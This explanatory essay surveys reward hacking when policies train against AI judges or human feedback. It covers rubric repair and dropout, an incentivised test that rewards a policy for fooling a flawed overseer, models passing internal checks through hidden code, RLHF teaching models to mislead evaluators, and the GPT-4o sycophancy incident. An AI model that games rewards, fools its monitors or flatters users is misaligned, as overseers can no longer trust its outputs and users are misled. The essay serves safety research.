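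The table applies the formula to three invented cases. In each, the judge scores one kind of answer a point higher than all the others.

| Kind of answer | Starting probability | Final probability, β = 0.5 | Final probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk that the judge overrates | 0.01% | 0.07% | 69% |
| Plausible wrong answers that the judge overrates | 30% | 76% | Over 99% |
| Excellent answers that deserve their score | 1% | 7% | Over 99% |

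The stronger penalty keeps the junk rare, but it also holds back the excellent answers. It gives little protection against the plausible wrong answers, because the starting model already writes them often. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a KL penalty didn't stop policies from exploiting judges that gave scores without reasoning.

Using the penalty also assumes that the starting model is worth staying close to. If that model already has some harmful tendency, a policy held close to it will probably keep the tendency, according to the essay. Removing it might take a lot of training with an accurate reward, which a developer with an unreliable judge can't provide.

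### Using several judges

Another approach is to train against several judges and reward each answer by the lowest score any of them gives it. A trick must then fool every judge to earn a high reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites research on groups of reward models, including a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues. According to that study's title, such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

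A policy learned to fool Zhou's panel of three models even though all three had to agree. Extra judges also require more computation, even when they share most of their errors. In a run with 76,800 answers to mark, five judges make 384,000 judgments.

### Attacking the judge before the policy does

In *adversarial training*, developers search for inputs that fool a model, label them correctly and add them to its training data. They can use it to find some of a judge's errors before the policy does. The essay's author doubted that fresh labels would make a reward model robust, because adversarial training pursues the same goal more directly and had still left other models vulnerable.

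FAR.AI reviews several examples, including language models that remained exploitable after extensive adversarial training. In Go, an attacker could decisively beat the ordinary version of KataGo after 0.3% as much training as KataGo itself had received. Against a hardened version, the attacker needed 6%, which is 20 times as much but still far less than it took to build the system.

Adversarial training can also give a false impression of success. One 2017 study found that image classifiers trained to resist small changes in a picture withstood the usual attacks but were still fooled by altered pictures designed against a different model. Robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy. One defence lowered a classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs of faces from 99.4% to 94%. In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed society,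 even though its definition of "solved" required only that nobody could exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

Written rubrics are easier to repair than a model's weights, because a developer can read and edit a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) automates this repair. A language model writes a rubric for a question, and an attacker model then tries to write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks.

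If a separate quality judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. This process runs for up to seven rounds per question, before any policy trains on the rubric.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, where the better answer in each pair should get the higher score. The repaired rubrics ranked the pairs correctly 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Both parts of the attack mattered, since accuracy fell to 72.8% when the system wrote test answers without trying to exploit the rubric, and to 71.7% when it looked for weaknesses without writing an answer. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also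 did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

These results have two limits. The same language model served as the attacker, the quality judge, the repairer and the reviewer, so a defect it can't detect could pass through every stage. The method also improves the rubric without improving the model that applies it. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak grader often credited answers that met only part of a criterion, and a better rubric doesn't necessarily prevent that.

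### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. If "well organised" is a criterion for thousands of questions, a policy can learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary. Yang, Guo and colleagues make such shortcuts less reliable by removing a random part of the rubric at each training step. They adapted this from *dropout*, a standard method that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them.

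Within a step, all the answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The selection of criteria changes the next time the prompt comes up. The grader still marks every criterion in one call, and the program ignores some of the results, so the method requires no extra grading.

The expected effect follows from a short calculation. Let w be a criterion's weight and δ the difference between an answer's result on that criterion and its group's average. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, the answer's lead over its group, before GRPO's usual rescaling, has

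average = (1 − f) × lead under the full rubric

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion worth 4 points and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 points seven times out of eight. Training therefore gets a noisier signal in favor of the answer that depends on one criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

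They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on separate benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run as the grader, served as the gold judge. The table gives the results for the largest policy. The last column gives the share of criteria that the grader credited and the gold judge rejected.

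| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropout therefore prevented about a quarter of the fall. The best scores were similar with and without it, so it is most useful to a developer who can't tell when the policy has peaked and may train too long. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data.

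In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters in an answer. The smallest policy gained nothing in medicine from 50% dropout. The researchers ran each condition only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

Rubrics often state the same requirement in several ways, which weakens the method. If three criteria all require clear organisation and the program drops each with probability 50%, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit, which raised the gold score further for both subjects and at every policy size. An opposite approach, which gave more weight to the criteria that best separated a policy's answers, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with an average gold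 score of 27.0 in medicine.

Dropout should help most with shortcuts that satisfy one criterion at a time. A trick that gets the grader to credit every criterion, such as a false note saying that the answer has already passed review, would work just as well whichever criteria were selected.

### Training a policy to fool its overseer

An ordinary training run may reveal little about whether these remedies worked, because a policy that doesn't exploit a judge's error in one run might exploit it in another with slightly different settings. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a harder test, which rewards the policy for fooling its overseer.

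The test needs two overseers. One has a known flaw and supplies the reward, and the other is a reliable reference. The policy earns more when the flawed overseer rates its work above what the reference would give. One way to write such a reward is

reward = flawed score + α × (flawed score − reference score)

where α sets the strength of the incentive. If the two overseers agree, the extra term is zero and the policy gains nothing by doing worse. Suppose an honest answer gets 4 from both, and a deceptive one gets 4 from the flawed overseer and 2 from the reference. With α at 0.75, the honest answer earns 4 and the deceptive one 5.5.

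The researchers used a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy gives a one-word clue, and a program picks words in order of their similarity to the clue until it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words picked before then. The overseers are also programs, so the researchers could give them exact flaws. A "negligent" overseer ignores two of the four bad words, and a "biased" one underestimates how similar two of the bad words are to the clue.

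They compared three arrangements. In the first, the overseer predicts the clue's score without help. In the second, called *consultancy*, the policy lists the words it is aiming for, and the overseer decides whether the program will pick them all. The third adds a trained critic, which points out bad words that the program might pick first.

| Arrangement | Overseer's flaw | True score, no incentive to deceive | True score, α = 0.75 |
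|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Overseer alone | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Overseer alone | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| With a critic | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| With a critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The negligent overseer, working alone, looks like a modest problem until the incentive is added. The true score then falls to 1.73, while the overseer still estimates 4.00. The critic almost eliminates the difference by pointing out bad words that the overseer would have ignored. It protects less against bias, because the biased overseer still misjudges the comparison even when the critic points to the right word.

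The critic works against negligence partly because the overseer no longer has to search the bad words, so its negligence can't affect the result. The researchers acknowledge that their code guarantees this. They suggest that anyone who claims a method will work on real tasks should explain which human weaknesses it covers and why. For a draft law, an AI could help a reader who fails to notice a loophole, but probably not one who is attached to a particular way of writing the law.

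Passing the test shows that a particular policy, with a strong incentive and a particular amount of training, didn't find a way to fool the overseer, but a better search might find one. The researchers also tried a program that sampled clues and chose those with the highest reward. With consultancy and a negligent overseer, the incentive lowered the program's true score from 2.16 to 1.09, a much larger drop than the language model's. The researchers suspect the program was better at exploiting random quirks in the similarity scores.

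The test also requires a reliable reference, which the tasks that most need scalable oversight lack. Developers can run it only on substitute tasks and then argue that the result carries over. The extra protection also slows training. The policy took about 50 steps to reach a true score of 2.7 with a sound overseer alone, about 200 with consultancy and about 300 with a critic. Each step with a critic also took roughly twice the computing power.

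### Checks kept out of the reward

Developers can also keep a check out of training altogether. If the check's result never affects the reward, no update directly favors answers that get past it. Shah and colleagues' advice about keeping monitors out of the reward is based on this principle.

A developer can also have the judge assess only part of the policy's work. In Google DeepMind's debate experiments, the judge saw only the text the players chose to show, not their private reasoning. No reward depended directly on how that reasoning looked, so it should be more informative to someone checking it for signs of deception. Rewarding the visible answer may still shape the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.

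Pressure also returns when developers act on a check's results. FAR.AI gives the example of a check used to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings. A company is unlikely to discard an expensive model after one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and try again, and each attempt gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models, and a developer keeps producing unsafe models until one passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is:

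1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The check is as accurate as before, but a pass on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first. Similarly, if machine learning researchers keep adjusting a model until it does well on the same test set, its score stops being a good guide to how it will do on new questions. A final check that played no part in the earlier decisions avoids some of this problem, as long as the developer doesn't retry against it too.

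A model that understands its situation might try to pass even a single final check. This would be much harder than exploiting a reward, because the model would have to guess what the check tests for and couldn't learn from failed attempts. FAR.AI's work on Go illustrates the difference. Its attack developed against KataGo won only about 3% of games against two other strong programs when used unchanged. But a human player on the team who adapted the attack to one of those programs was winning frequently after a few games.

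Tools that examine a model's internal workings are even harder for the model to fool deliberately, because it has no direct control over its own weights. That protection disappears if developers train the model to pass the tools' checks. The optimiser changes the weights, and it could produce a model whose internal workings pass those checks while a hidden code determines what the model does.

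## How direct human feedback compares

Repairing an AI judge takes new labels, extra models or repeated training, and none of these removes every error. Developers could instead remove the AI judge and train on human feedback. But people use "human feedback" for three arrangements, one of which still uses an AI judge.

### Three kinds of human feedback

In *live scoring*, a person scores each answer that the policy writes during training, and that score is the reward. This method uses no learned reward model, but a single run can need tens of thousands of human scores.

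Standard RLHF needs far fewer human judgments than having people rate every answer. People compare only a sample of answers, and a reward model trained on their choices, which is itself an AI judge, scores what the policy writes.

*Direct preference training* uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It trains the policy on the recorded pairs and does not score new answers.

In live scoring, an undeserved reward is always a person's mistake. In RLHF, it may also come from a reward model that wrongly predicts what the person would choose. In direct preference training, the policy can copy people's mistakes and generalize wrongly to answers that nobody compared.

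### How direct preference optimization works

The best-known form of direct preference training is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As before, π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. RLHF uses this relationship in one direction, by fitting a reward and then searching for the policy that goes with it. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

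r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a reward. Apart from the last term, an answer's implied reward is positive if the policy makes the answer more probable than the starting model does, and negative if less probable. Z(x) is very hard to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels out.

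If y⁺ is the answer a person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Training adjusts the policy's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs. Developers use the same calculation to fit a reward model, except that here the reward comes from the policy's own probabilities.

At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both implied rewards are zero and the policy gives each answer a 50% chance of being the one the person chose. With β at 0.1, doubling the chosen answer's probability and halving the other's raises the chosen answer's 50% to only about 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the other's has to grow by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes to each token can add up to this, because an answer's probability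 is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens, making each about 5% more likely is enough.

The size of each update depends on how wrong the policy is about the pair. The pair gets a weight of about 0.05 if the chosen answer already leads by 3 points of implied reward, and about 0.95 if it trails by 3 points. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without these weights could cause the model to degenerate.

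DPO doesn't train against an AI judge, because no learned model scores the policy's outputs. The policy can copy mistakes in the fixed labels, as in weak-to-strong training, but it can't discover new ones by trial and error.

### Whether it removes the robustness problem

The critic who argued that a weak judge means more labels are needed, not that training is less safe, also thought that DPO should completely resolve the concern about ordinary RLHF, but not about recursive schemes or others in which AIs help with oversight. Rafailov and colleagues were more cautious and left open how overoptimisation might appear in DPO, their method.

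A year later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measured this effect as a rise and fall in quality. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven penalty strengths. With weak penalties, most of the largest models were at their best after a quarter of the data and got worse after that. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two implied rewards, was less prone to the problem. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

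This happens because comparisons give no information about answers outside the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely at the start. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has looked at C. A policy that gives A and B 45% each and C 10% has the same loss as one that gives A and B 1% each and C 98%, because the loss depends only on the balance between A and B. The loss therefore doesn't prevent the policy from moving toward C, even though nothing in the data favors it.

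The researchers saw this drift in a small artificial task with a single comparison between two action sequences. DPO and both related losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, while the probability of the compared sequences fell.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) disagrees that this is the same problem. It argues that DPO can't overoptimise a reward model because it never uses one to score new answers, and that DPO's decline comes from overfitting to the training pairs. But it also says that one of DPO's weaknesses is a bias towards answers unlike those in the data, so the dispute is mostly about the cause and what to call it. *From Approximation to Emergence* says more broadly that both methods can push a policy beyond what the preference data covers.

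Developers face a similar difficulty because the available measurements don't show when to stop training. Among models of the same size, those whose implied rewards ranked pairs of summaries more accurately didn't write better summaries.

A later experiment found that a model can learn to rank answers accurately without learning to write correct ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model with the DPO loss to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implied reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but the model produced no valid routes when asked to write them. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data ranked 98.0% of the pairs correctly.

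Razin and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward on everyday preference data, using six language models. The implied rewards depended more on exact wording. Raising the reward for one answer could leave the reward for another with the same meaning unchanged, or lower it. Ordinary reward models therefore did better on paraphrased or translated answers, but implied rewards did about as well or better on mathematics and code.

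Researchers have also tried to fix the loss itself. *SquareχPO* (2025) describes χPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that adds a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that increase, about 7, while the added penalty grows with the increase itself. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tested χPO on artificial problems with three possible answers. χPO beat DPO in one case. In another, DPO risked choosing a poor answer whose reward it had overestimated, while χPO discounted the high estimate for the best answer and also chose a worse one. The paper's own method worked in both cases, but a language model chooses among far more than three answers.

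### People as the target

Even a perfect method of learning from human choices would learn the mistakes in those choices. Suppose that 55% of the time, people choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally good one that doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement then adds about 0.2 to the reward. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^2, or about 7.4. If the starting model agreed with users half the time, the trained one would agree 88% of the time. This increase doesn't depend on errors in a reward model or on DPO's drift, since both methods aim at the same best policy.

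Human choices do seem to have this bias. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that, in a set of comparisons collected by Anthropic, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. Optimising against models fitted to such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with or please people at the expense of accuracy.

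*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

No person scored answers during training. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments on the same kind of question and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they first watched how people check code and found that people write a few simple tests, so they based the training reward on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation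 between people's own verdicts.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written each one.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
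|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so it compares how convincing their wrong outputs were. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

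Both the original and the trained question-answering models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more plausible and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, even though it failed the evaluator's first test. When the researchers trained the models on the correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

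*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the experiment's code that left the policy little to learn except how to sound convincing. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the policy was given fewer than 500 tokens of each during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given the question and the argument but none of the story, so they had no way to check whether an answer was right.

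Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. Under the original conditions, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no reward hacking.

When the replication's researchers used the newer model but kept the original restrictions on the story, accuracy stayed near chance and they again saw no hacking. But they counted training as hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose, whereas Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people approved more answers while accuracy hardly changed. Testing whether that effect also disappears would require a new study with human evaluators, which the replication didn't include.

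*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They defended shortening the text as common in widely used training software, and said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues respond that the original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented its setup as ordinary RLHF.

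The critique is convincing about the question-answering results, which no longer show what ordinary RLHF does when the judge can see the evidence. They may still apply when a person judges a report too long to read. The critique weakens the programming result less. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs' length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

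### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users had a similar problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind the service at the time. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the users' ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse, because they can favor agreeable answers.

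The checks before release mostly looked good. Automated tests found no problems, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The trial shared a weakness with the training reward, since both relied on whether users liked the answers.

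The release was complete by April 25. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when numerical tests look good.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes. It also didn't explain how it turned the ratings into rewards. Users hadn't seen the answers the model wrote during training, so a learned model probably predicted how they would rate them. If so, the case involves an AI judge as well as human approval.

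Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' approval has led a deployed system to mislead people. But they distinguish such training from standard RLHF, where paid labelers follow instructions and often judge answers to someone else's question. A user asking for personal advice has more reason than a labeler to reward agreement.

### Human labelers with AI critics

An AI critic could show a labeler a fault that the labeler would miss in three minutes of reading. Wen and colleagues mention two studies of this idea, by Saunders and colleagues (2022) on summaries and by McAleese and colleagues (2024) on computer code. They single out the first for testing its critics on subtle, misleading errors, which most research on AI assistance hadn't done. Such tests matter because a critic that finds only obvious faults wouldn't help with answers that training has made convincing.

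The training method determines what a critic is optimized for. Saunders and colleagues trained theirs to imitate criticisms that people had written, so it wasn't rewarded for persuading anyone. McAleese and colleagues used RLHF. They fitted a reward model to people's ratings of criticisms and trained the critic to score well on it, so the critic was itself trained against an AI judge. It could score higher by finding real faults, or by describing harmless code in a way that impressed raters.

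A critic can help a human labeler catch wrong answers but also lead them to reject right ones. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and a labeler working alone accepts 14 of those. A critic then objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. If the labeler believes every objection and accepts the other answers, they accept only 6 wrong answers but reject 14 of the 70 right ones. This may still be better for training, since accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But if developers reward the critic for changing the labeler's mind, it can get more reward by objecting to everything.

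In the 2026 debate experiments, critics rewarded for persuading an AI judge learned to bluff. Human labelers might check a critic's claims more carefully than those judges did, or less carefully when they have only three minutes. The experiments included no human labelers, so they don't show which is true.

### Costs and weaknesses side by side

Wen and colleagues paid readers $1.50 for an incorrect verdict and $3 for a correct one. At those rates, live human scoring of one run by Lyu and colleagues, which involved 76,800 judgments, would cost roughly $115,000 to $230,000.

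| Method | What the policy is optimised for | Number of judgments | Main cost | Errors that developers can correct | Where judging fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live human scoring | The person's score | One per answer, all by people | Wages | Slips that a second person would notice | Work that people lack the time or skill to check |
| Standard RLHF | A reward model's score | People judge a sample; the reward model judges every answer | Labels, including fresh ones as the policy changes | Reward-model errors that people recognise | Where people fail, and on answers unlike the labeled ones |
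| DPO | The recorded choices | People judge the pairs once | Labels | Wrong or missing comparisons, by collecting more and retraining | Where people fail, and on answers that the data leaves open |
| Human feedback with a critic | Usually a reward model's score | As in RLHF, plus criticism of the labeled answers | Labels and the critic | Faults that the critic finds and the person can confirm | Faults that both miss, and convincing false objections |
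| RLAIF | An AI judge's score | One or more per answer, all by AI | Computing | Errors found by testing against trusted labels | Plausible wrong answers and features the judge overrates |
| Debate with an AI judge | The judge's verdict after criticism | Several AI votes per debate | Computing for both debaters and the judge | Errors that the critic can demonstrate | Claims that the judge can't check |

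Debate adds more overhead than just running an extra model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions, and the rest trained it as a critic. The researchers also made each update smaller, with a learning rate one-quarter as high, to keep training stable. They still expect debate to work better with more capable policies than repeatedly updating a reward model would, because a more capable policy is also a more capable critic. They didn't compare the two methods experimentally.

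### Head-to-head comparisons

The most direct comparisons of human and AI feedback are *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where the two did about equally well, and the Constitutional AI study, where AI feedback did better on harmlessness under instructions that favored it. Both studies used tasks where people can form a reasonable opinion of an answer. Both also measured success by people's preferences, so an assistant that had learned to please people without being right could do well.

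Other comparisons keep the human choices the same and change how training uses them. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* also reports better results for DPO than for RLHF, and attributes the difference to errors in the reward model. Removing the explicit judge can therefore help in practice, even though DPO has its own form of overoptimisation.

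Google DeepMind's debate experiment had no human-feedback arm, so it can't show whether debate is better than paying people for feedback. An experiment comparing the two on the same problems would have to include people marking solutions alone and with a critic, at equal cost, and check the trained policies' answers against the correct ones.

For tasks that ordinary labelers can't judge, researchers can use a design called *sandwiching*, which Bowman and colleagues formalised in 2022. Non-experts judge the work with help from an AI, and the researchers check whether their judgments match those of experts. In the contract example, labelers without legal training could judge drafts alone, with a critic, or after a debate, while lawyers supplied the gold labels. To see how well each method holds up when used for training, the researchers would need to train a policy on each kind of feedback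 and have the lawyers grade each trained policy's drafts. A critic that helps labelers judge ordinary drafts might not help with drafts from a policy that has learned what the critic misses.
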